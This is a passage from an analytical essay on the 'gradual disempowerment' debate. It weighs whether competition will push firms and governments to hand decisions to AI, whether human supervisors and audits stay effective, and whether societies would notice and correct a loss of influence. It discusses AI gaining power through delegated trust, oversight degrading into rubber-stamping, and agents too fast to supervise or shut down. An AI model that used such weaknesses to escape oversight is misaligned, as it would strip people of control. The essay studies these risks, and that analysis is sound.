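Trammell does not appear to have published a direct reply to Kulveit. The economists who criticised his essay with Patel mostly disputed other parts of it. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) separates questions such as how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who actually pays a tax. Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* takes up the objection that people will keep paying for things only a person can provide. Whether property would stay secure has had much less attention. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger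 Zvi Mowshowitz, who isn't an economist, complains that people making economic arguments about AI often fail to notice their own key assumptions.

The closest thing to an answer came in June 2026, when Patel interviewed Trammell together with Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. "We don't have any political economy in any of our models," Imas said, mentioning it as a limitation. Trammell went further, saying he expects the rules that reserve judging and law-making for people to be temporary, because political systems run by AI will probably out-compete the others once they are much more efficient.

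Trammell left institutions out of the model, but he evidently doesn't believe they will stay as they are, and his view of where they are heading is close to Kulveit's. That view is harder to reconcile with his and Patel's earlier claim that people should be able to keep democratic control of the state. Voters might in principle still direct a government in which AI systems do the work, but Trammell didn't explain how.

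Patel also asked in the interview whether labour's share of income could be high in a world where machines spread through space and copied themselves. Trammell thought it could, "the way we usually count it", because national accounts cover only consumption and investment. If statisticians don't count what AI systems do for their own purposes, a high labour share could coexist with an economy that people mostly don't control. The labour share is therefore a good indicator only while nearly all economic activity is for people.

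Economists responding to pessimists make the same demand as Kulveit, that assumptions be stated explicitly. *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, tells readers to take no particular assumption for granted and to "ask to see them spelt out". It responds to a popular scenario by the firm Citrini, in which AI replaces office workers, they stop spending, and the economy shrinks. Imas had worked out what that outcome would require. The owners of AI would have to reach a hard limit on what they wanted to buy, and also decline to invest the rest of their income, even though AI had made investment unusually productive. He considers this very unlikely. This is a good use of a simple model, because it turns a vague fear into two conditions that people can debate.

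### When it is reasonable to hold institutions fixed

Every model holds something fixed. An economist studying how automation affects wages can reasonably assume that the courts keep working, since otherwise she couldn't separate the effect of automation from that of a coup. Such an assumption becomes a problem when the outcome the model predicts would change what it holds fixed, and that change would alter the prediction.

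Korinek and Lockwood's model of an annual tax of about 4% on AGI capital shows the difference. The model helps a government that wants to serve its citizens decide how patient to be, and assuming that such a government exists is appropriate for that purpose.

The same model doesn't show that people would be safe without wages. In the model, AI systems hold nearly all the wealth and do nearly all the work, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government stops listening to its citizens under these conditions. The model can't test this claim because its tax rate doesn't respond to citizens' loss of influence.

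The next table starts from 1,000 units of AI capital. In its last column, the rate people can enforce shrinks by a tenth each year, from 4% to 3.6%, then to 3.24%, and so on. Both the one-tenth decline and the growth rates are invented.

| Growth of AI capital before tax | People receive in the first year | Ten years later, rate stays at 4% | Ten years later, rate shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 40 | about 72 | about 28 |
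| 100% a year | 40 | about 33,500 | about 12,500 |

With slow growth, people end up poorer than they started and their income keeps falling, which would eventually become absolute disempowerment. With fast growth, they receive about 300 times as much as at first, even though their claim on the AI systems' capital has fallen from 4% to 1.4% and is heading towards zero. This is relative disempowerment, and it would not show up in statistics on living standards alone.

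Kulveit's objection is therefore correct for one use of the model and irrelevant to the other. But the table also shows that the outcome depends on how fast people's hold on the government weakens, which neither *Gradual Disempowerment* nor the February essay estimates. With 10% growth, people's income falls if the enforceable rate shrinks by more than roughly 6 to 9% a year. With 100% growth, the rate would have to shrink by about half every year for income to fall, unless a government abolished the tax.

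## Whether competition forces institutions to hand decisions to AI

How quickly people lose control of companies and governments depends partly on how many decisions those institutions hand to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make them hand over a great many. A company whose managers approve every investment and choice of supplier will make decisions more slowly than a rival that leaves them to AI, and eventually it will make worse ones. The rival will take the company's customers. It will also attract the company's investors, because it can grow by copying AI systems instead of spending years training human experts.

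Governments compete too. A country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind one that gives AI more power. Kulveit and colleagues also give two reasons a government might prefer AI even without rivals. AI administrators can work around the clock and apply a new rule almost at once. And as long as the government controls them, they don't take bribes, build up a following or refuse orders because of personal convictions.

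Hardly anyone disputes that competition will reward firms for using AI, but a company could use AI everywhere and still leave the important decisions to people. The gradual disempowerment argument therefore depends on the stronger and much less obvious claim that competition will also reward firms for no longer checking what the AI decides.

Narayanan and Kapoor think firms that give up control will mostly suffer for it. They made this case in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, eleven weeks after Kulveit and colleagues posted their paper. They were arguing against people who expect superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), not replying to the paper.

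### Where AI slows down

Narayanan and Kapoor place a stage between invention and diffusion called innovation, which means turning a new method into products. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan also divides diffusion into early adoption by individuals and adaptation by organisations, and gives each stage its own measure and speed limits.

| Stage | What happens | How to measure it | What slows it |
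|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | Companies build products | Trials of how much a product helps professionals | Products that can do a task, but not reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals start using the products | Surveys | Learning to use them well and safely |
| Adaptation | Organisations and institutions change | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms and changing laws and norms |

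Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect society slowly even if research becomes extremely fast, because the later limits lie outside the AI system. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. AlphaZero could lose games harmlessly and needed only a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving and collecting data, but this took over two decades because a crash may kill someone. Much of the knowledge in organisations is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each sector, or even in each firm.

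These limits matter most for consequential decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a list of about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most rely on simple statistical techniques that are decades old, and none use the kind of model behind today's chatbots. One reason is that complicated models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The sepsis tool that did badly in hospitals based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. Its test results therefore partly reflected what doctors had already recognized.

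The list is good evidence that institutions are slow to adopt new AI in such areas, but weaker evidence that they are slow to hand over decisions. An official who always follows the score from an old formula has handed over as much judgment as one who follows a neural network. Institutions could therefore hand over many decisions to technology far less advanced than the newest AI.

Others dispute that advanced AI would diffuse slowly once it existed. This is the first of six claims by Narayanan and Kapoor that *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years.

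### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the word "intelligence" confuses the debate. They think power matters instead, and define it as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little in body or brain from their distant ancestors but have far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge.

On this view, humans lose control of AI in two steps. AI first turns its growing capability into power, and that power then escapes human control. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could stop a very capable AI from gaining power, so they try to make sure it acts in human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining power. They borrow methods from engineering and computer security: giving a system only the access it needs for its task, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when it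 crosses a set threshold.

This distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle the argument with Kulveit and colleagues, who describe AI systems that never need to seize power because people keep giving it to them. Narayanan and Kapoor say a system will have to prove reliable in less important decisions before an organisation lets it make consequential ones. That would screen out an AI that stole paperclips when told to get some as quickly as possible. But a system that did well would be trusted with more consequential decisions, so the process that protects the organisation is also the ordinary way for AI to gain power.

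How much an organisation loses by keeping people in charge depends on the kind of decision. In chess, a person working with a program can hardly improve on its moves. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like this. For example, they expect trained people with simple tools to forecast elections about as well as any AI, because the results depend so much on chance. Where speed is essential, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the steps that must be fast and leave people in control of the whole system.

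If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people working with AI decide just as well as AI alone, a firm that kept people in charge would have to pay them without getting better decisions. Under tough competition, the firm could keep them only if their judgment improved decisions by more than it cost, and Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with chess doesn't show that it would.

### When checking pays

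Their commercial argument partly fills this gap. They predict that market forces will keep people in control, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". Whether this holds for a particular firm depends on a few quantities.

A hypothetical company lets AI place orders with suppliers (all the numbers are invented). The AI gets 2% of orders wrong, each wrong order costs 1,000 dollars, and an employee who checks the orders catches half the mistakes. Checking therefore prevents an average of 10 dollars in losses per order. If checking costs 4 dollars an order, a company that checks will outcompete one that doesn't. The table varies these assumptions one or two at a time.

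| Situation | Saving per order placed | Cost per order placed | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gets 2% of orders wrong | $10 | $4 | Yes |
| AI gets 0.5% wrong | $2.50 | $4 | No |
| AI gets 2% wrong, but outsiders bear four fifths of the loss | $2 | $4 | No |
| AI gets 2% wrong, but the employee catches only a tenth of the mistakes | $2 | $4 | No |
| AI gets 0.5% wrong, and the employee checks only the riskiest tenth of orders, which contain 80% of the mistakes | $2 | $0.40 | Yes |

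Narayanan and Kapoor predict that the risks of letting AI do large tasks from start to finish will naturally discourage ceding too much control. This fits the opening case well. But as AI improves, mistakes become rarer and the commercial reason to check every order disappears, so in this example the deterrent weakens.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of the gradual disempowerment argument here. They write that if a person has to approve every AI decision, in most cases either the person becomes a "rubber stamp" or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. That is very close to what Kulveit and colleagues predict, but the two sides disagree about what would replace such approval. Narayanan and Kapoor favour audits, monitoring and systems that pass risky or uncertain cases to a person, as in the bottom row of the table. These checks can remain profitable long after checking every decision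 has become unprofitable, which is a serious reply to the claim that competition forces firms to choose between full oversight and none.

Firms have much less reason to be careful when outsiders bear most of the losses. Narayanan and Kapoor say this led to races to the bottom in American meatpacking, steamboats and garment factories, and that regulation ended them by making companies pay for poor safety. They think self-driving cars show that careful companies can also win in the market. Waymo was careful and leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and its owner then gave up on it. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit.

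The self-driving example covers only a few companies in an industry where crashes make the news, and Cruise fell behind partly because a regulator stepped in. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe social media as a contrasting case. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, but researchers still dispute how much harm the algorithms do, and neither customers nor regulators have forced much change. Gradual disempowerment would probably resemble social media more than self-driving cars, since there would be no single event like a crash to investigate.

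The commercial argument also covers only outcomes the company regrets. Kulveit and colleagues are at least as worried about AI that does exactly what the company asks. If AI discovers that the company would earn more by lobbying against a law, or by making its product harder to give up, the company's auditors won't record an error. Careful oversight that protects the company's aims from faulty AI does nothing to keep those aims close to what people outside the company want.

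### Competition between states

Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason for governments to race each other into careless use of AI, because the resulting accidents would happen mainly in their own countries. They compare AI with nuclear power, which had no equivalent of the nuclear arms race and faced a strong backlash in many countries because of accidents and the fear of them. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. Kulveit and colleagues consider the incentives particularly strong in military applications, economic planning and diplomacy, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not answer their claim about competition in the military case.

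Outside the military, the claim about states looks weaker. A ministry that keeps its human officials doesn't go bankrupt. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious and enormous cost. Public bodies can evidently stay inefficient for decades without a rival replacing them. If governments hand civil administration to AI, they will probably do so to get cheaper services or more obedient officials. Voters can argue with a government about those reasons more easily than they can argue with a competitor abroad.

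### Supervision as a job

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if AI does more of the work, people will spend more of their time controlling it and specifying what it should do. They point out that factory work has already changed in this way, from working by hand to monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and checking quality. Truck drivers also inspect the truck, keep food at the right temperature, make repairs and deal with customers, and much of this is harder to automate than motorway driving. It is also hard to specify exactly what one wants, as anyone who has paid another company to write software knows.

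This forecast may be their best reply to Kulveit and colleagues, though they don't present it as one. If firms can't run without human supervisors, they have to pay those supervisors, governments can tax the wages, and the supervisors can strike or refuse orders. Implicit alignment would then survive even if people's work changed almost completely.

The supervisors' bargaining power then depends on whether they contribute anything. One test is what would happen if they all stayed home for a month. They would have real bargaining power if output fell or costly mistakes piled up. If the only thing missing was the signature the law requires from them, their bargaining power would last until someone changed the law. The number of supervisors also matters. In the bottom row of the table, one employee can cover ten times as many orders as before, so unless the company grows tenfold, it needs fewer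 people, and fewer people can object to what it does.

Research on people who supervise machines is discouraging. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a machine's score did not make people's decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them, because participants anchored on the score. In another study, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) quotes Green (2022), who concluded that people "are unable to perform the desired oversight functions" and that rules requiring human oversight help legitimise faulty algorithms. Green would rely on oversight by institutions instead. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) similarly warns about people whose role shrinks to quickly endorsing whatever option the machine generates.

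None of these works is a response to Kulveit and colleagues, and most of this evidence concerns people who review one recommendation at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want to rely on that kind of review either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes it from oversight by a person *on the loop*, who monitors the system and steps in for exceptions, or *over the loop*, who sets objectives and reviews overall results. Someone over the loop can supervise far more decisions but notices harm to individuals late. The anchoring experiments provide little evidence about how well such a person would do.

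AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, may be even harder to supervise. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), agents can act and interact with each other too fast for people to follow, and emergency shutdowns may not work. Even effective oversight can be expensive, and it can undermine the main reason for buying an agent, which is that it works without supervision. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' view of the incentives, at least for agents.

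Supervision can also succeed as a safety measure and still give people little influence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of an interdisciplinary seminar, defines effective oversight by whether it reduces the frequency and severity of harm. A supervisor could meet that standard without any say in what the system is used for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives two conditions that come closer to influence. The system's behaviour must respond to a person's reasons, and it must be traceable to someone who understood it and could have changed it. A supervisor who meets both conditions has some control, though possibly only on behalf of an employer.

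### How much "normal" concedes

Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have responded to *Gradual Disempowerment* by name. Neither their September 2025 guide nor their November 2025 joint statement with the *AI 2027* team mentions gradual disempowerment. Their book planned for 2027 may discuss the argument.

They clarify in the guide that a long chain of causes lies between a more capable AI and its effects on society, which gives individuals, organisations and governments many chances to intervene. They add that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the AI system itself, and they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. This makes the view harder to use against Kulveit and colleagues, because showing that people could and should intervene doesn't show that they will. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people should keep control but predict that competition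 will make it too costly.

Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that competition in fields such as law and science is so strong that productivity gains from AI lead to arms races that don't ultimately benefit society. For example, if one side in a court case used AI to produce three times as many filings, the other side might have to do the same, and neither could safely stop. The lawyers might keep full control of the AI throughout and still have no choice about using it.

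In their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that if companies develop and deploy it within the next decade, things will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view of AI as normal technology would then have failed. If strong AGI arrives more gradually, they think their framework may remain helpful along the way, but they regard the endpoint as too far off to foresee or plan for.

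Kulveit and colleagues assume AI that outperforms people in nearly all jobs, and they set no date for it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, so they disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about the decades before such AI exists. Someone could accept their forecast and still believe that competition would push people out of decisions once people lost that advantage.

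Even the intermediate period might involve a lot of delegation. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of Apple executive Tim Cook's decision-making. The post observes that people turned to brain power when machines replaced muscle power, and that it isn't clear what they would turn to next. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the joint statement that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. They answer that people would control AI systems and decide how to use them. So if AI did nearly all the thinking at a company and a few people signed off on its plans, the two sides could disagree only about whether those people were really deciding.

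In a joint statement published in the magazine Asterisk, proponents of AI as normal technology and the *AI 2027* team agree that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including technology companies and government decision-making. The *AI 2027* team adds in a footnote that it might make sense to hand over important responsibilities later, once developers have rigorously shown that the systems are safe enough. This agreement is encouraging, given how different the two groups' expectations are. But the rule is voluntary, and a company that expected to gain by breaking it would have the motive Kulveit and colleagues describe for handing decisions to AI.

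### What adoption figures count

Most data on the use of AI don't measure how fast institutions are handing decisions to it. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people confuse deployment, which makes a product available, with diffusion, which is how widely people use it. For example, almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

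People can also use AI without delegating decisions to it. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but many of the uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before, and a doctor who asks for a second opinion still makes the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor think that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation will stop doctors from delegating more to AI.

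Those figures are now old, but newer figures of the same kind would also be a poor measure of how much firms let AI decide. A firm that drafts emails with AI and a firm that lets AI set all its prices both count as users. Counting the firms that use AI agents would be more informative because agents can act without approval, though some firms may require them to get it for anything important.

Kulveit and colleagues propose better measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. Surveys of AI use don't measure either. Even a steep rise in both wouldn't show that competition was the cause, since managers might delegate to save effort. Competition will only displace firms that keep people in charge if firms that hand decisions to AI can earn more or charge less.

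To test whether competition forces institutions to hand decisions to AI, researchers would have to compare firms in the same industry that kept human approval of important decisions with firms that gave it up. If the firms that kept it maintained their market share as AI improved, the claim would look much weaker. The researchers would also need to know whether supervisors were really checking the decisions they approved, which a firm could test by planting errors and seeing how many they caught. Counting how often supervisors overrule the AI wouldn't be enough, because a low number might mean either that the AI was nearly always right or that nobody was paying attention.

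## Whether societies would notice and correct the loss of influence

Competition may push people out of decision-making, but people who see this happening can object, organise and change the rules. The gradual disempowerment argument holds only if they fail to do so or react too late.

Whether societies would fail to correct the loss of influence depends on two kinds of feedback. *Reinforcing* feedback amplifies a change. A firm that replaces workers with AI makes more profit, spends some of it on lobbying against limits on AI, and can then replace more workers. *Correcting* feedback counteracts a change. The workers who lost their jobs might elect a government that taxes the firm until hiring people makes financial sense again.

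Jedlička's main objection, that gradual scenarios contain only the reinforcing kind and leave out organised opposition, also covers Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk.

The charge is slightly too strong, because *Gradual Disempowerment* addresses the objection that the economy, culture and the state might keep one another in check, and gives reasons why such checks could fail.

### Who goes through the door

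Jedlička blames the missing opposition on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. A weaker version accepts that society also influences technology, but holds that technology has the greater influence. He prefers an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

Kulveit and colleagues are determinists of a different sort, because they think competition drives people to adopt AI. They cite Allan Dafoe's argument that people may be free to refuse a technology for a while, but that economic and military competition limits the possible outcomes in the long run. A firm may refuse AI, for example, but it will lose customers to firms that use it. Because individual freedom to choose is not enough, a critic has to explain how people would choose together. Several of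 the mechanisms Jedlička proposes are attempts to explain this.

Whether societies correct a loss of influence depends partly on how people interpret events. People respond to what they believe is happening, and their response has real effects even if the belief is false. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Voters can therefore turn against AI without proof that it caused harm. Jedlička notes that it matters less whether AI caused a round of layoffs than whom the public blames for it. Voters might demand limits on AI because young graduates can't find work, even if remote work turned out to be the main reason. But a mistaken belief can also prevent a correction, since people who blame interest rates or immigrants for jobs lost to AI will demand the wrong remedy.

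Shared beliefs can then turn into organised action, which sociologists call mobilisation. Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, who broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He sees possible precursors to something similar in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. He also expects a countermovement of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs and incomes depend on AI companies.

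The machine-breakers in these examples lost, and Jedlička says that their direct impact was often short-lived. English workers later won unions and the vote, but it took generations, and employers needed them the whole time. The history makes conflict seem likely, which is all Jedlička strictly claims, but it gives little reason to expect the people who lose their jobs to win.

His next mechanism is lock-in, in which an early decision can settle how a technology develops long after the reasons for the decision have gone. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped one gauge to replace more than twenty. Decisions about whether to publish AI models or keep them private could last as long. Lock-in isn't a form of correction, because it would preserve a ministry that had come to depend on AI just as it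 would preserve a strong labour law passed early.

Jedlička also expects AI to spread unevenly, so he doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The European Union has a tradition of workers' rights and social insurance that may soften the loss of jobs, while the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* anticipates this point, arguing that if some countries give up part of the economic benefit to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least power. That would be a serious problem if those economies could dictate terms to the others. Otherwise, the more cautious countries would be poorer but would still govern themselves and set an example for everyone else.

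People who feel they are losing a freedom often try to get it back, a response psychologists call reactance. Someone whose AI tutor, carer or employer keeps telling her what to do may come to resent AI in general. But other people will become attached to it. Jedlička describes a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded strongly within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort while separated from their mothers. People who grow up with such machines may defend them against any government that tries to restrict them.

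### The social singularity

A technological singularity usually means a point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms society. Jedlička's *social singularity* is a sudden break in how society behaves that comes from expecting such a point, so it can happen before the technology exists. He reserves the term for reactions strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest and slow regulation don't count by themselves. A prediction of disempowerment might therefore turn out false because people believed it and acted to prevent it.

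This is a good point about forecasting, but it doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, because they describe what they expect if nobody intervenes and say that intervening is still possible. A successful backlash would be the outcome they hope for.

The idea is also hard to test. According to Jedlička, a social singularity could stop AI from advancing or fail to stop it, and a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades. Events might also follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out without apparent warning. He offers this as a wider range of scenarios, not as a predictive model, and acknowledges that experts predict revolutions badly. But because almost any course of events would fit his account, we can't use it to estimate how likely a permanent loss of influence is.

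### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor are more specific about how a society could adapt. In their founding essay on AI as normal technology, they recommend *resilience*, a concept they take from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens. Resilience is a system's capacity to deal with harm while keeping its core values and functions. They reject the alternative of *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning the publication of models.

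Narayanan and Kapoor divide their policies into four groups:

- **Protecting the foundations of democracy**, especially those that AI weakens, such as the free press and fair labour markets.
- **Building the capacity to respond**, with more technical expertise in government, research on risks and transparency from developers.
- **Defences that help whatever AI turns out to be**, such as early warning systems, compulsory reports of harm and protection for whistleblowers.
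- **Spreading AI and its regulation more widely**, through open models, more competition and several regulators instead of one.

They think people with very different views of AI could support the first three groups. They admit that the last group might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and would pursue it cautiously.

Many of these policies would also help against gradual disempowerment. A free press makes a loss of influence easier to see, and competition makes it harder for one company to buy a legislature. *Gradual Disempowerment* also recommends better measurement and stronger democratic processes. The disagreement is mainly about whether such policies would be enough.

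Narayanan and Kapoor's account of resilience, however, deals largely with shocks, such as accidents, attacks and sudden jumps in what AI can do. After a shock, a government knows that something has happened and can compare the damage with what was there before. No single event marks a slow loss of influence, so an early warning system would miss it unless somebody had decided in advance to measure it.

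The same is true of Kapoor and Narayanan's latest defence of the policy, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). It answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks that the dangers of AI justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. Their best evidence comes from computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers could take down major websites. Companies responded with better software, automatic testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, and governments did not have to restrict access to computers. But the owner of a website knows when it has crashed and has a reason to fix it, while a firm that gradually stops listening to its staff may see no problem to fix.

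Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that resilience needs a competent government, and that the American government has lost much of its capacity to act as procedures and opportunities to block decisions have accumulated over decades. They report that the federal government has yet to take concrete action even where both sides of the debate agree, such as on transparency and audits. This is a problem for resilience, because the policy depends on many public bodies working together. The government lost this capacity for reasons unrelated to AI, so AI would not need to weaken it much further for the policy to fail.

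### Agents that bargain for citizens

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier suggests that AI itself could make correction easier. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, and he doesn't mention the gradual disempowerment paper. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people affected by a nuisance could settle it privately if bargaining were easy. Bargaining is usually hard because people have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce the deal. Krier imagines everybody having a personal AI agent that knows their preferences and can do all this in a moment.

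One of his examples is a delivery truck that pays a "clean air fee" to the people whose street it uses. Suppose 40 households live on the street (the numbers are invented). Ten have a child with asthma and want 40 cents each time a diesel truck passes, and the other 30 want 5 cents, for a total of 5.50 dollars. If a detour costs 3 dollars, the truck's agent chooses it. If the detour costs 8 dollars, the agent pays the 5.50 and the truck drives through, so the company saves 2.50 and every household gets what it asked for. Without agents, striking such a deal might cost the company 200 dollars in staff time, so the council either bans all trucks or lets them all through.

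Millions of people may each lose too little influence to make organising worth the trouble, a problem that matters a great deal to gradual disempowerment. Easier bargaining through AI agents would help. Krier describes 10,000 residents whose agents form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting a factory's pollution. For decisions about a community's values, he would have the agents vote, with equal weight for each person regardless of wealth. Kulveit and colleagues' remedies similarly include AI delegates that could represent people faithfully and keep up with faster competitors.

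The example works only because the residents have a right to clean air. If the truck had a right to use the street, the residents would have to pay at least 3 dollars for it to take the detour. Krier acknowledges this, says the choice of starting rights is constitutional, and leaves it to democratic politics. He also acknowledges that poor people may sell their rights cheaply because they need the money, and that courts must enforce the deals. He would give everyone a basic allowance of AI services, much as the state provides public defenders.

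The hardest problem for Krier, which he takes from Acemoglu, is that no higher authority can enforce a government's promises, so a government can agree to a bargain and later break it. He answers that public records of every deal would make breaking one more embarrassing, and that automated audits would make corruption harder to hide. But embarrassment works on governments that fear losing office. If a government no longer needed its citizens and could ignore their votes, the citizens' agents would be bargaining over rights that the government could cancel.

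A reader who commented under the essay raised another difficulty, that some of the effort of bargaining is useful because it shows that people mean what they say. Job applications have already lost some of their value as a signal now that AI can write them in bulk. The same could happen in politics. A march of 100,000 people worries a government because each of them gave up a day, but 100,000 messages from AI agents may not show that people care about the issue.

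People would also need AI agents that acted in their interests. David Rothschild discusses this problem in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, written for the National Bureau of Economic Research as a comment on a different work, *The Coasean Singularity?*, which concerns AI agents in ordinary markets. He distinguishes assistant agents, which act for consumers, from the service agents that businesses put on their websites. A service agent may appear to help the customer, but its incentives are those of the business.

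Rothschild expects consumers to eventually bring their own agents, but he warns that large platforms could stop outside agents from communicating freely with the businesses on them. These "walled gardens" would keep switching costs high, and the platforms would take most of the gains. Krier instead expects switching to cost almost nothing, so that people would quickly abandon a disloyal agent. Who is right may depend on whether regulators force platforms to admit outside agents, so the proposal again needs a government willing to act against powerful companies.

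Rothschild adds that people often don't know exactly what they want, and that an agent may be most useful for helping them find out. A good shop assistant does this too, but for far fewer people. A company that controlled the agents advising a hundred million people could influence what they asked for as well as whether they got it.

### When one remedy creates another problem

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that profit from AI have reasons to influence both the state and culture, and more money to do it with. This could make it harder for people to correct their loss of influence by using the state to protect themselves from changes in the economy, or by using culture to put pressure on the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of the tobacco industry, which for decades used its wealth to shape policy and public attitudes.

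Tobacco is an odd example, because smoking in America has fallen steeply since the 1960s. Doctors, courts and legislators eventually defeated a rich industry that fought them in both politics and culture. The correction took decades, and millions of people died in the meantime, but it shows that pressure across several systems doesn't always succeed.

The other part of the reply is that a remedy in one system can *shift the burden* to another. Public payments, for example, can leave people dependent on the state. Regulating AI companions and AI-made media to protect citizens' culture would likewise give a government power over what they read and whom they talk to. Giving voters more direct control would limit that power, but voters whose opinions AI had changed would then steer the government badly.

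Kulveit and colleagues are also pessimistic about their own proposals. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will gain more by evading a rule when the activity it forbids is more valuable.

This shows that each remedy has a drawback, but not that the drawback is as large as the benefit. Some measures protect several systems at once. For example, independent courts can enforce a worker's contract, protect a newspaper and stop an unlawful arrest. The argument is strongest against plans that rely on one institution for all protection, such as a government that pays everyone's income and also decides what they may watch.

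Correction also requires people to notice the loss. Sahoo argues in *Memetic Capture* (2026) that people would notice losing their jobs or their votes but might not notice a change in culture, because culture shapes what they want. If AI companions slowly made people care less about self-government, few would mind losing it. Sahoo therefore wants citizens' assemblies with binding powers to approve new kinds of cultural AI before companies release them.

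This concern is reasonable, but Sahoo overstates it. People argue constantly about what phones and social media are doing to them, and parents notice when their children want different things. Uneven change also helps, because a country or generation that has changed less can see what the others have lost. If silence counted as proof that AI had captured people's preferences, no evidence could count against the theory. Assemblies that approve culture in advance are a clear case of shifting the burden.

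A simple model, with an invented formula and numbers, helps locate the disagreement. Suppose people start with 100 units of influence and lose 5 a year to competition. They also win some back each year, depending on how much influence they have left to fight with and how much of their loss they have noticed. The yearly gain is 0.4 × influence left × loss noticed ÷ 100.

| Influence left | Won back each year if people notice the whole loss | Won back if they notice a third of it |
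|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 70 | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

People who notice all their losses see their influence fall to about 85 units, where they win back as much as they lose each year. People who notice only a third of their losses always win back less than the 5 units that competition takes each year, so they end up with no influence. If competition took 12 units a year, even people who noticed every loss would end up with none. People win back little early on because there is little anger, and little later because they lack the power to act on it. Jedlička stresses the anger and Kulveit and colleagues stress the loss of power, but neither side has estimated the size of either effect.

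### Policy myopia

Sahoo (2026) offers a more pessimistic version of the reply in the workshop paper *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. Sahoo argues that AI systems competing for attention will make visible crises crowd out slow problems. Governments would then move money and experts from prevention to emergencies, hand more decisions to AI to save time, and gradually lose the people who could have questioned those decisions. Meanwhile, the AI systems would keep pursuing the values they were given years earlier.

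Sahoo puts the loss of skill into an equation:

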